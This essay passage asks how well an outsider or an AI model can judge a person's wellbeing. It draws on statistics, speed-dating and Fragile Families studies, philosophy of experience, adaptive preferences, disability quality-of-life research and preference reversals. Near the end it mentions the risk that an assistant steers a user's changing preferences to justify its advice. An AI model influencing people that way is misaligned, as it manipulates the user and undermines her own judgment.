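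Some philosophers put autonomy on the list, so that living by one's own informed judgment is itself part of a good life. Ruth might then be better off in a job she had thought through and chosen than in the same job taken because the assistant recommended it. A comparison of only pay, sleep and friends would leave this out.

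## Can an outsider grasp unusual values and experiences it has not had?

Ruth may mind short nights far more than most people do. If so, what her assistant has learned from other people will mislead it unless it has enough evidence about her. A different problem arises if she faces a choice about something neither she nor the assistant has been through, such as having a child. Some philosophers doubt that any amount of evidence could tell an outsider what such an experience is like.

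### Why estimates drift towards the average

Suppose the assistant has to estimate how much Ruth minds losing sleep, and her messages contain four relevant remarks. Each remark is a noisy measurement, because she may have been ill that day or joking. Relying only on the four remarks could easily produce an extreme estimate by chance, but relying only on what people are usually like would discard the evidence about Ruth.

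Statisticians often take a weighted average of the two. Gelman and Hill explain the method in a textbook chapter, *Multilevel linear models*, using measurements of radon gas in Minnesota homes. The county with the highest average had only two measurements, so they doubted that its radon level was really so high, and the method moved its estimate towards the state average. For people, the formula is:

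Weight on personal data = between-person variance / (between-person variance + noise variance / number of observations)

The between-person variance measures how much people's true levels differ, and the noise variance measures how far a single remark tends to stray from the person's true level. Suppose these are 1 and 4, and Ruth minds losing sleep 3 units more than the average person does. The table shows the method's estimate for her, averaged over the remarks she might have written.

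| Relevant remarks | Weight on Ruth's own data | Estimate (units above average) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Statisticians accept this pull towards the average because it improves the estimates overall. With four remarks from each person, it halves the average squared error compared with taking everyone's remarks at face value. But it makes the estimates worse for people more than about 1.7 units from the average, who are about 8 percent of the population if people's true levels follow a bell curve. Ruth is one of them, and her expected squared error becomes two and a half times as large.

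Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the baseball player Roberto Clemente. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits well-known data on 18 batters from the 1970 season. After 45 turns at bat, Clemente had a batting average of .400. The usual method moved his estimate towards the group's average of .265 and predicted .290 for the rest of the season, but he hit .346.

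Taking Clemente's early record at face value would have been about as wrong in the other direction. It would also have been a bad rule for the other players. Johnstone, for example, started at .333 and then hit .222, so his good start was probably luck. It is hard to tell a player like Clemente from one like Johnstone after only 45 turns at bat, and the assistant would have the same difficulty after four messages about sleep.

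Pericchi and Perez recommend assuming from the start that exceptional people are more common than the usual model implies. The estimate for someone whose record is far from the group's is then pulled less toward the group average. Their methods based on this assumption had smaller squared errors than the standard method, and the resulting 80 percent prediction ranges included Clemente's result, while the standard ranges did not.

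Eight years of messages may contain very little about sleep, and 36 complaints from one terrible fortnight are not 36 independent observations. Ruth has woken up tired or rested every morning of her life, so she starts with far more evidence about her sleep than the assistant has, though the assistant can reduce this advantage by asking her.

### Reactions that depend on the match

Some facts about a person may be impossible to predict because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel studied 350 students who went to speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students filled in a half-hour questionnaire covering more than 100 traits and preferences, including what they wanted in a partner. Each student then had about twelve four-minute dates and rated how much they liked and desired each person.

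Each rating partly reflected how much the student liked people in general and partly how popular the other person was. The rest reflected the student's particular liking for that person, which is what dating companies promise to predict. This was the largest part, at about 35 percent of the variation in the ratings.

The researchers used random forests, a method that combines thousands of decision trees and can find patterns nobody thought to look for, such as a trait that appeals only to people with low self-esteem. From the questionnaires, the method predicted 4 to 18 percent of the variation in how much people liked their dates in general, and 7 to 27 percent of the variation in how popular they were. It predicted essentially none of the liking specific to a pair. All but one version did worse than giving every pair the same average score.

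The method could detect particular liking when it had the right information. Using the students' impressions from just after each date, it predicted 16 to 29 percent of the variation in that liking. The best predictor was how much chemistry they had felt, which is nearly the same thing as the liking the researchers were trying to predict.

Joel and colleagues point out that many tiny effects might show up in a much larger sample, and that age or religion might matter more among people who differ more than these students did. They didn't ask the students to predict whom they would like, so the study doesn't show that the students knew better than the software. Ruth's feelings about a manager she hasn't met may be just as hard to predict, both for her and for her assistant.

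A much larger dataset did little better at predicting how lives turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables per family. Most of the data came from interviews and home visits between a child's birth and age nine. After training their models on the real outcomes for half the families, the teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

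The best models had about 20 percent less squared error than predicting the average for everyone when the outcome was grades or material hardship, but only about 5 percent less for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams made large errors on the same few families. These tended to be furthest from the average, such as families whose children had unusually high or low grades.

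The families made no forecasts, so we can't tell whether a mother would have foreseen an eviction that the models missed. The teams also worked in 2017 with survey answers, not eight years of private messages. Still, the result suggests that thousands of facts about someone may not be enough to forecast her life accurately.

### How language models flatten differences

Language models don't apply the weighting formula explicitly, but their answers show a similar effect. On 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, digital twins varied less from one another than the people they copied did.

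Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, traced part of this pull to the way developers train models. Ziaei gave models descriptions of real people from twelve countries, each about 60 words long, with details such as age, religion and trust in others. The models then answered six questions from the World Values Survey in the role of those people. Before Llama 3.1 70B was trained to follow instructions, the spread of its answers was 122 percent of the spread of real people's answers. After the first stage of that training, it was 59 percent, while accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point.

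The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other questions from the survey, matched 57.9 percent of people's answers, but its answers had only half the spread of theirs. The model kept 70 to 87 percent of the spread in Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11 percent in Nigeria. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) likewise found that models gave less varied self-descriptions when simulating people from marginalised racial and gender groups.

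Predictions based on weak evidence should vary less than the truth does, so less spread is not always a fault. If the evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with people's real answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error have half the spread of those answers. In Ziaei's test, giving everyone in a country that country's most common answer would have matched 63.2 percent of the answers, more than any of the models did.

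Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or flatten the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate them. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in simulated answers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which tested eight models, includes an example of flattening. When one model simulated the most conservative and the most liberal people on a sensitive moral question, both sets of answers clustered on the same neutral rating. Either error would be bad for Ruth, since her assistant might treat her as a typical woman of her age and politics, or overlook how her views differ from other people's.

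These studies mostly used short descriptions, and an assistant with years of a person's messages ought to do better. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simulated people remained too alike even when the model had information about how each individual behaved, and attributes this to the models' architecture. Results from models such as GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, are limited evidence for that conclusion. The simulations that Park's team built from two-hour interviews did resemble the individual more than a generic person.

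*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested assistants more directly, measuring how well models could infer a user's preferences from long conversation histories. The models were right 48.9 percent of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6 percent when it was neutral and 33.0 percent when it went against the stereotype. Removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so the main difficulty seems to have been interpreting the evidence rather than finding it.

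The models did worst, at 17.5 percent, when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from somebody else's, and Ruth's messages must be full of her brother's likes and dislikes. The best models available now are well ahead of those from late 2025, but a higher average score could come entirely from typical users, so we would need evidence that a newer assistant does better on unusual preferences in particular.

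### Knowing what an experience is like

Models can also get an experience wrong because the people who wrote about it had never had it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used answers from 3,200 people to compare models' simulations of a group with what its members said about themselves and with outsiders' attempts to imitate them. Simulations of people with impaired vision were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. One model, speaking as someone with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by saying that it might be unable to see the Mexican border or read statistics, although blind people regularly read statistics.

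Wang and colleagues explain that authors seldom state their identity, so a text that mentions blindness may well come from a sighted person. The four models they tested date from 2023. Ruth's assistant also has an advantage over those models because it knows which messages she wrote. But her messages may not be enough if words can't convey the experience.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the best-known argument for this kind of limit in 1974, by asking what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. Nagel argued that we could learn everything about a bat's brain and behaviour and still not know what this is like for the bat. Imagining ourselves flying around in the dark would tell us only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does. He thought people can often take up one another's point of view, but that this gets harder the more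 they differ.

Frank Jackson made a related argument in 1982 about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out. David Lewis and others replied that Mary learns no new fact and only gains abilities, such as the ability to imagine red. Jackson later gave up his conclusion, but on both his original view and Lewis's, Mary lacked something before she left the room.

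An assistant that has never been tired could be in Mary's position. It might know what short nights do to reaction times, hormones and marriages, and have no idea what exhaustion is like. (Whether software has any experiences at all is disputed, but it has certainly never worked a night shift.)

But an adviser may not need to know what an experience is like to know how good or bad it is for someone. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that it is much worse than a mild headache, because patients say so and will go to great lengths to avoid another stone. Mary could know before leaving her room that a neighbour would be happier with a yellow kitchen than a grey one. Nagel's and Jackson's arguments undermine an outsider's advice only if the value of an experience depends on some quality that people's words and choices don't reveal.

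Lack of experience is more plausibly an obstacle when the comparison is subtle. Ruth might have to weigh six months of dull tiredness against pride in supporting her brother. She has felt both and can try to imagine them together, while her assistant has only what she and others have said about them. If she says the tiredness would be "a bit grim", the assistant may not know how grim she means, and the comparison depends heavily on that.

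### When the person has not had the experience either

Nagel and Jackson compare someone who has had an experience with someone who hasn't, but in many of the biggest decisions, nobody involved has had the experience. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about such choices. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have known without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. A fully transformative experience does both, and Paul's main example is having a first child.

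People usually try to make a big decision by imagining what each option would be like, then weighing how good and how likely that outcome is. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't decide whether to have one this way, because she doesn't know what it will be like to have and love that child, and so can't judge how good it would be. Even an accurate preview might not be enough, since she would judge it by her present values, and parenthood could change them.

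The night job is not transformative for Ruth in this way, because she has worked nights before. Having a child would be new to her, so Paul's argument gives her no advantage over her assistant. She knows how it felt to look after her brother, which may help her imagine some of what parenthood would involve. The assistant has learned from thousands of parents' accounts. It isn't obvious which of them is closer to knowing what motherhood would be like for her.

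Ruth would gain an advantage over the assistant once the child was born, since she would know the experience directly. But she would never live those years without the child, so if she later said that having the child was the best thing she ever did, she would be comparing a life she knew with one she had to imagine. The assistant might still have better evidence about how people fare without children.

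### Using other people's reports

An obvious reply to Paul is that Ruth can ask parents. A single stranger's report improved forecasts in the speed-dating experiment described earlier, and an assistant could collect reports from thousands of parents.

How well this works depends on how closely Ruth resembles the people who made the reports. Without observations of how she reacts to motherhood, the formula gives her own data zero weight and predicts the group average for her. Suppose 80 percent of women in circumstances like hers are glad they had a child. The assistant could correctly say that her chance of being glad is about 80 percent, but it might have no way of knowing whether she belongs to the other 20 percent. It could narrow the estimate by finding out which women were glad, but some of what matters may depend on the match between her and a child who doesn't exist yet.

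The reports could also be misleading. Parents may be reluctant to admit regret. Women who expected to hate motherhood are less likely to have become mothers, so the 80 percent figure may not apply to a woman who shares their doubts. Paul raises a deeper problem by imagining a woman who could become a vampire and whose friends have all done so and say it is wonderful. They may be sincere, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and she has to decide whether their enthusiasm gives her a reason to become one too.

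Still, Ruth has no observations of herself as a mother either. A good average of other people's experiences could be more accurate than her imagination if she is fairly typical, but badly wrong if she is unusual. In that case, her own guess might be better if she knows what makes her different, such as a need for long periods alone that she has never mentioned to anyone.

Paul also objects to deciding this way, even if the forecast is reliable. Suppose Ruth had always expected to love being a mother, and gave up the idea only because a survey found that people like her were happier without children. Paul thinks this would be a strange and alienated way to choose, because Ruth would be setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal decisions of her life and treating herself as one more member of a population.

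This is an objection to how Ruth would decide, and it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. She could also use both the survey and her own point of view, by reading the survey, talking to her friends and asking herself whether the things that made other mothers unhappy would bother her. People already use other people's experience this way when they decide whether to move abroad or have an operation, and few would say they have stopped thinking for themselves.

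Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. If Ruth wanted a child for that reason, an accurate forecast of her satisfaction could still miss part of what she was choosing. The assistant would have to know how much she valued that discovery, and the parents' satisfaction ratings would not show this.

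## When can an outsider say that a person's preferences are distorted?

Parents who say they are glad they had a child may be judging by values that parenthood gave them. Something similar may happen to people who say they are content despite having lived for years with too little food, money or freedom. They may be right, or they may have stopped wanting what they could not get. Philosophers call a preference shaped by someone's limited options an adaptive preference. They disagree about when such a preference is a bad guide to what is good for the person.

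An AI that could recognise distorted preferences would sometimes know people's interests better than they do. But outsiders often think other people's lives are worse than they are, and a model could learn to make the same mistake.

### Sour grapes and hungry widows

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster uses a fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. On the utilitarians' view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to give them to somebody else.

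*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) recounts an example that the economist Amartya Sen found in a 1944 survey, taken after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of widows did. The widows were in fact more malnourished and had more of the related illnesses, but a government that sent doctors wherever people complained most would have sent them to the men. Sen's explanation was that women were used to less food and worse health, so they were satisfied with less.

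Sen made a similar argument about Indian states. People in Kerala, which had the highest literacy and life expectancy, reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, where schools and clinics were very poor, reported some of the least. Sen suggested that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising their own illnesses.

But comparisons between individuals show the opposite. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2022) found in a 2014 national survey that people of lower social status reported more illness. An earlier study they discuss found that the odds of reporting an illness were 49 percent higher for people with no formal education than for those with more schooling. Poor people may still overlook some illnesses, but they don't seem to overlook so many that they report less illness than the rich.

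Jyani, Prinja and colleagues asked 2,311 Indian adults to imagine various states of ill health (*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, 2023). For each state, participants said how many years of perfect health would be as good as ten years in that state, so an answer of seven gave it a value of 0.7. People who were already ill gave the same states lower values than healthy people did. If people generally minded illness less once they had experienced it, we would expect the opposite. However, the ill participants had not necessarily experienced the states they were asked to imagine.

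### Rival tests for distortion

Elster judges a preference by how it arose. It is adaptive in the bad sense if it results from an unconscious process that turns people against what they can't have. A fox who admitted he couldn't reach the grapes, and deliberately learned to like the fruit on a lower branch, would pass this test.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people often adjust their desires unconsciously and are better for it. An adult who once dreamed of being the world's best opera singer may have stopped wanting this without noticing, and few people would call the new career plans distorted. Nussbaum looks instead at what the person wants. She considers even an unthinking habit of wanting basic goods, such as nourishment or bodily safety, more reliable than a carefully considered preference for going without them, which she considers unreliable.

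Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses Serene Khader's definition of an adaptive preference, which has three parts. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and we believe she might change it if she examined it and had better conditions. Khader drops Elster's requirement that the preference form unconsciously, because people can accept deprivation for sensible reasons.

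Another approach lets the person judge her own preferences. A preference that began as an adaptation is sound if she endorses it on reflection. This avoids relying on an outsider's list of goods, but someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough. If very little is required, almost any preference would pass, while requiring full information would bring back the problems with ideal advisers.

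Suppose a widow called Kamala has for years eaten last, and too little, so that her children have enough. She says her health is fine and she prefers things this way. When a friend asks her to think hard about it, she says that a good mother eats last. If there were more food in the house and she talked it over, she would probably eat properly. The table shows the result of each test in two cases, one where Kamala's wants shrank without her noticing and one where she chose this deliberately.

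| Test | If her wants shrank unnoticed | If she decided deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious process (Elster) | Distorted | Not distorted |
| Conflict with basic goods (Nussbaum) | Distorted | Distorted |
| Conflict with flourishing, and open to change (Khader) | Probably distorted | Probably distorted |
| Her own reflection | Not distorted | Not distorted |

If the former opera enthusiast's dream faded unconsciously because it was out of reach, the change would count as distorted under Elster's test, but Nussbaum and Khader would see nothing wrong with it.

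Even if Kamala's preference is distorted, she may not be wrong about what to do. Begon reports Khader's point that the widows' attitude could be a rational response to circumstances that were unlikely to change. They may have cared more about their children's wellbeing than their own, or expected well-fed children to look after them later. Begon therefore separates the complaint that an adaptive preference is a poor guide to the person's interests from the complaint that it is a poor guide to what society owes her. Kamala's contentment doesn't show that she is owed less food than a man who complains.

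On Begon's account, a preference is a poor guide to someone's interests if she would be better off giving it up and getting what she then wanted. Kamala would be better off if she wanted more food and got it. But if she wanted more and there was none to spare, she would be just as hungry and less content. An outsider could therefore be right that she needs more food but wrong that she should take a larger share of the food available.

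### How outsiders rate disabled lives

Nussbaum's and Khader's tests require a judgment about which lives lack something important, and people without disabilities often make that judgment badly. For *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (1994), Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues asked emergency care providers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Eighteen percent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 percent of people who had such an injury said they were. Seventeen percent of the providers expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 percent of the injured group reported one.

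These guesses matter because emergency staff advise patients and families soon after an accident. If they were injured themselves, 22 percent of the providers would want no attempt to save them, and another 23 percent would want only pain relief. The comparison group leaves out people who died after refusing treatment, some of whom might have been less glad to survive. But even if these missing people made up a third of the whole group and none of them would have been glad to be alive, about 61 percent of the whole group still would have been.

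Doctors' views do not seem to have become much more positive since then. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practising American physicians, and HealthDay News (2021) reports that 82.4 percent of them thought people with significant disability had a worse quality of life than other people.

One explanation for the gap is that people adapt, so their lives really do become better than outsiders expect. Another is that they start to use the rating scale differently. Suppose a man rates his quality of life at 8 out of 10 before a spinal injury, 3 a month later and 7 after two years. He may feel nearly as well as he did before, or he may feel much worse but now give a 7 to a life he would once have rated 5. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* explains that such a change in how people use the scale can make it impossible to draw conclusions about adaptation from their ratings.

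*Response shifting* reviewed 14 studies of patients' accounts of their illness and found evidence in ten that patients had changed their standards. Many patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, and some had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research suggesting that changes in how patients use the rating scale can't be the main reason their ratings differ from healthy people's guesses.

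Outsiders also make the usual forecasting mistakes. A doctor who imagines being paralysed thinks about stairs and catheters, forgets the friends, meals and television that would fill much of the day, and underestimates how well people adapt.

The two groups may also mean different things by quality of life. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* reports that young wheelchair users who defined it mentioned achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which standard health questionnaires don't explicitly measure. *A Matter of Taste?* studied people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who were living with a feeding tube. When asked about quality, they named the good things they still experienced and treated their handicaps as facts of life. If the two groups do mean different things, a patient and a doctor could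 give very different ratings even when they agree on what the patient's days are like.

Disability may still lower wellbeing in some cases. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, cites two long-running national surveys in which people who became disabled had a lasting fall in wellbeing. Marsh also mentions a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. The study's title refers to a "happy majority", yet 58 percent of the participants did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Apparently someone can be happy in such a condition and still not want everything done to prolong their life.

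### Barnes's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that people too easily use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. If a list of basic goods includes physical health, someone who is happy with a disabled life seems to prefer going without a basic good, and that preference would be unreliable by Nussbaum's test. But the two sides disagree about whether a disabled life is worse, so anyone who applies the test is assuming an answer. Begon sees a risk of circularity, because Nussbaum builds the list by consulting people with reliable preferences, and people's preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on the list.

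Barnes also points out that critics could use the same reasoning against almost anyone. They could tell a gay man that he is happy only because he has adapted to being gay. People once thought it was common sense that gay people's lives were worse, and people have a terrible record of judging minorities' wellbeing. Barnes therefore sees many dismissals of disabled people as testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word less credit because of prejudice.

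Marsh replies that the objection applies more strongly to some statements than to others. Suppose Anita, who has always been deaf, says that she is happy and values being deaf. She is in a far better position to know this than a stranger who imagines her life is a nightmare. But if she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never lived. A hearing person who claims that deafness would have made them less happy has the same problem. Someone who had lived both as a deaf person and as a hearing person would be better placed to make the comparison than either of them.

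Marsh also doubts that the comparison with gay people would persuade a sceptic, who can consistently say that being blind is a misfortune and being gay is not. A hermit who claims to lose nothing by having no interest in other people could also make Barnes's appeal to past mistakes, and many people who trust disabled people would doubt the hermit. Marsh still concludes that people should trust disabled people's reports more than they do. Everyone adapts to misfortune, so a critic who doubts only disabled people's contentment is being selective.

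However, people sometimes report being content when something is harming them. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared what people said about their health with their medical test results. The self-reports substantially understated how many had high blood pressure or lung disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people probably just needed to know their results and had not adapted to poor health.

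The tests gave the researchers evidence of harm that did not depend on their opinion of anyone's life. Evidence of malnutrition also gave Sen good reason to doubt the widows' statements about their health. The emergency staff had no such evidence against a paralysed woman's statement that she is glad to be alive. She is reporting her own attitude, which an X-ray of her spine can't disprove.

If independent evidence of harm is what justifies doubting someone's preference, it may hardly matter whether the preference is adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), Dorsey criticises philosophers' "relentless focus" on such preferences. Kamala, who has accepted hunger, needs food whether she accepted it because there was none to spare or because a preacher told her to fast. Knowing that she adapted would give an outsider a reason to look for harm, but not evidence of it.

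### Deliberating with the person

To guard against error, Khader proposes that outsiders work out what to change together with the person concerned. They begin with a vague, minimal idea of a good life, which they hope people in different cultures can share, and fill in the details through discussion. The method is meant to help development agencies working with poor and oppressed women, but it also demands a lot of anyone who claims to know that a preference is distorted.

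Khader describes three mistakes an outsider might make when judging that someone's preferences are distorted. The first is to treat a choice as proof of what someone wants when she is making the best of bad options. The second is to overlook a trade-off that other people have forced on her. A woman who risks catching HIV from her husband may care a great deal about her health, but fear losing his income or facing violence if she refuses sex without a condom. The third is to see an unfamiliar way of living well as deprivation.

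To avoid these mistakes in Kamala's case, an outsider would have to know what food she could get, what would happen if she took more of it, and what she thinks a good life for a mother involves. Much of this has to come from her. Khader also thinks people in such conditions seldom completely stop wanting good things for themselves. Kamala might accept hunger but fight a brother-in-law who tried to take her house. An outsider who noticed this would have a better idea of what she might want if she had more choice.

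The last part of Khader's definition is a prediction about whether the person might change her mind after discussion and in better conditions. We could test this by providing both and asking her again, but a changed answer alone would be weak evidence. If the outsider controls the food supply, Kamala has a reason to say whatever the outsider wants to hear. Discussion can also persuade people of things that are bad for them. Nussbaum makes this point about educational videos that an Indian women's organisation made to show women their options. If the videos had instead persuaded women to hide at home all day, nobody would think they had revealed the women's true preferences.

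The Notre Dame reviewer asks why Khader calls a reasonable response to bad circumstances an adaptive preference, since nothing is wrong with the preference itself. This objection seems right about Kamala if she chose deliberately. She already wants her children to eat and would like to eat too, so she needs more food rather than different preferences. Khader also admits that some people would not choose to flourish even after discussion, and that such cases are difficult for her theory.

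### What a model could detect

A model that learns from choices would easily make the first of Khader's mistakes. Suppose Kamala has three children and enough food for three proper meals each evening. She gives one to each child and goes without. From 300 such evenings, a model could conclude that she puts her children first, or that she doesn't want dinner. The two explanations predict different choices only when there is a fourth meal, and Kamala has never had enough food for one.

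Years of dated messages could give an AI assistant more evidence that a preference is distorted. Suppose that six years ago Ruth applied for a daytime job at a museum and told a friend it was everything she wanted. After the museum turned her down, she wrote that the place had seemed dull and she had never been keen. Her assistant could notice the change even if Ruth had forgotten it. That would be some evidence of sour grapes, but she might have learned at the interview that the museum really was dull, or deliberately talked herself out of her disappointment. The assistant would learn more by asking her whether she would apply if the job came up again than it could from the old messages.

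A model can also learn the majority's view of which lives are good. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with the rating procedure, not necessarily with justice. Suppose 90 people who can walk and ten wheelchair users rate an answer that calls life in a wheelchair a tragedy. If 60 of the people who can walk and one of the wheelchair users approve of it, its approval rate is 61 percent. Training would favour the answer, although nine of the ten people with experience of that life rejected it.

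Researchers haven't yet shown how often this happens with judgments about disabled lives. But when the models in Wang's study imitated people with impaired vision, their answers were often close to those of sighted people doing the same imitation. If an assistant has learned from people who have never been paralysed that paralysis is a tragedy, it might treat a paralysed user's contentment as a symptom. It would then repeat the emergency staff's mistake with far more people than any doctor sees.

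Some researchers want AI to correct human preferences instead of copying them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, arguing that evolution shaped people's values for short-term survival and loyalty to a tribe, not for flourishing in large modern societies. On this view, a model would have some reason not to accept Kamala's hunger just because she does. But developers would have to decide which preferences are flaws, and Barnes's objection applies to them as much as to philosophers. The physicians in Iezzoni's survey might well have classed contentment with a severe disability as a flaw.

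Talking with the user, as Khader recommends, would help a model only if the conversation revealed what she wanted without steering her towards an answer. *Constructive Alignment* points out that satisfying the preferences she ends up expressing doesn't show whether the conversation revealed her preferences or steered her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. All eight either risk encouraging the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or make it too cautious. Kamala's case shows why these problems are hard to avoid. An assistant that judged its advice by her present preferences might leave her hungry when there was food to spare. But if it used the preferences she would have after talking to it, it could justify anything it could talk her into.

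## Is there always a fact about what is good for a person?

Kamala might want one thing now and another after talking to her assistant. There may be no fact about which of these preferences reflects what is good for her, in which case neither she nor the assistant could know which one does. The same could be true of Ruth, although we have mostly assumed that one of her jobs is better for her even if nobody knows which.

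There might be no fact about which job is better for Ruth if she has no preference until somebody asks for one, or if the two jobs cannot be ranked. Her values might also change with age, or because of the job she takes. These problems are most serious if what is good for her depends on her attitudes. If wellbeing were only pleasure, one job could still be better for her because it was more pleasant, however often she changed her mind.

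### Preferences that depend on the question

People sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

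The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, at 6 percent. Indifference doesn't explain the result, because students rated their original preference as just as strong when they later reversed it as when they didn't. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less.

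In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier choices and prices before taking a final answer, and they still reversed 56 percent of the time. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) list replications by several other teams. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had three times chosen a very likely win of 400 points over an unlikely win of 1,600. He had priced the likely win at 400 points each time, but the unlikely one at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

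His answers equally support the view that he really preferred the likely win and overpriced the other bet, and the view that his prices were right and his choices wrong. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, because people seem to form them in response to the question. Ruth might pick the $80,000 job if her assistant asked which one she wanted. If it asked how much money she would accept to give up each offer, she might name a higher figure for the $140,000 job, because a question about dollars draws attention to the salary.

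This doesn't mean that all preferences are so fragile. The bets in each pair had nearly the same average payoff, so a student who reversed lost little. If one bet had offered both a bigger prize and better odds, hardly anyone would have reversed.

### Options that nobody can rank

Two options might also be impossible to rank for someone whose values are settled. The main argument for this is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced and Joseph Raz later used. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, presents it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy:

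1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. If two bags of rice weigh the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier than the other. But slightly improving one of the careers doesn't make it better than the other, so it seems that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good.

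Chang uses an example about taste to answer the obvious objection that one career is better and we don't know which. Someone tries a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on how drinks taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be missing.

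This helps less with careers, because Ruth is not the authority on how a job will turn out. Chang's other example is a committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. But a careful committee can still miss something, and an AI that had read more might notice it.

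Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it shows. Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Others think that "better" is vague, like "bald", so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Chang thinks the careers are comparable but on a par. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they weren't equally creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. A series of tiny improvements would lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and no tiny improvement should make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as someone might argue that adding one grain of sand can never create a heap.

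Ruth doesn't need to settle that dispute. If the jobs are incomparable or on a par, or if "better" is too vague to apply, nobody could know which job is better for her, because it isn't true of either job that it is better.

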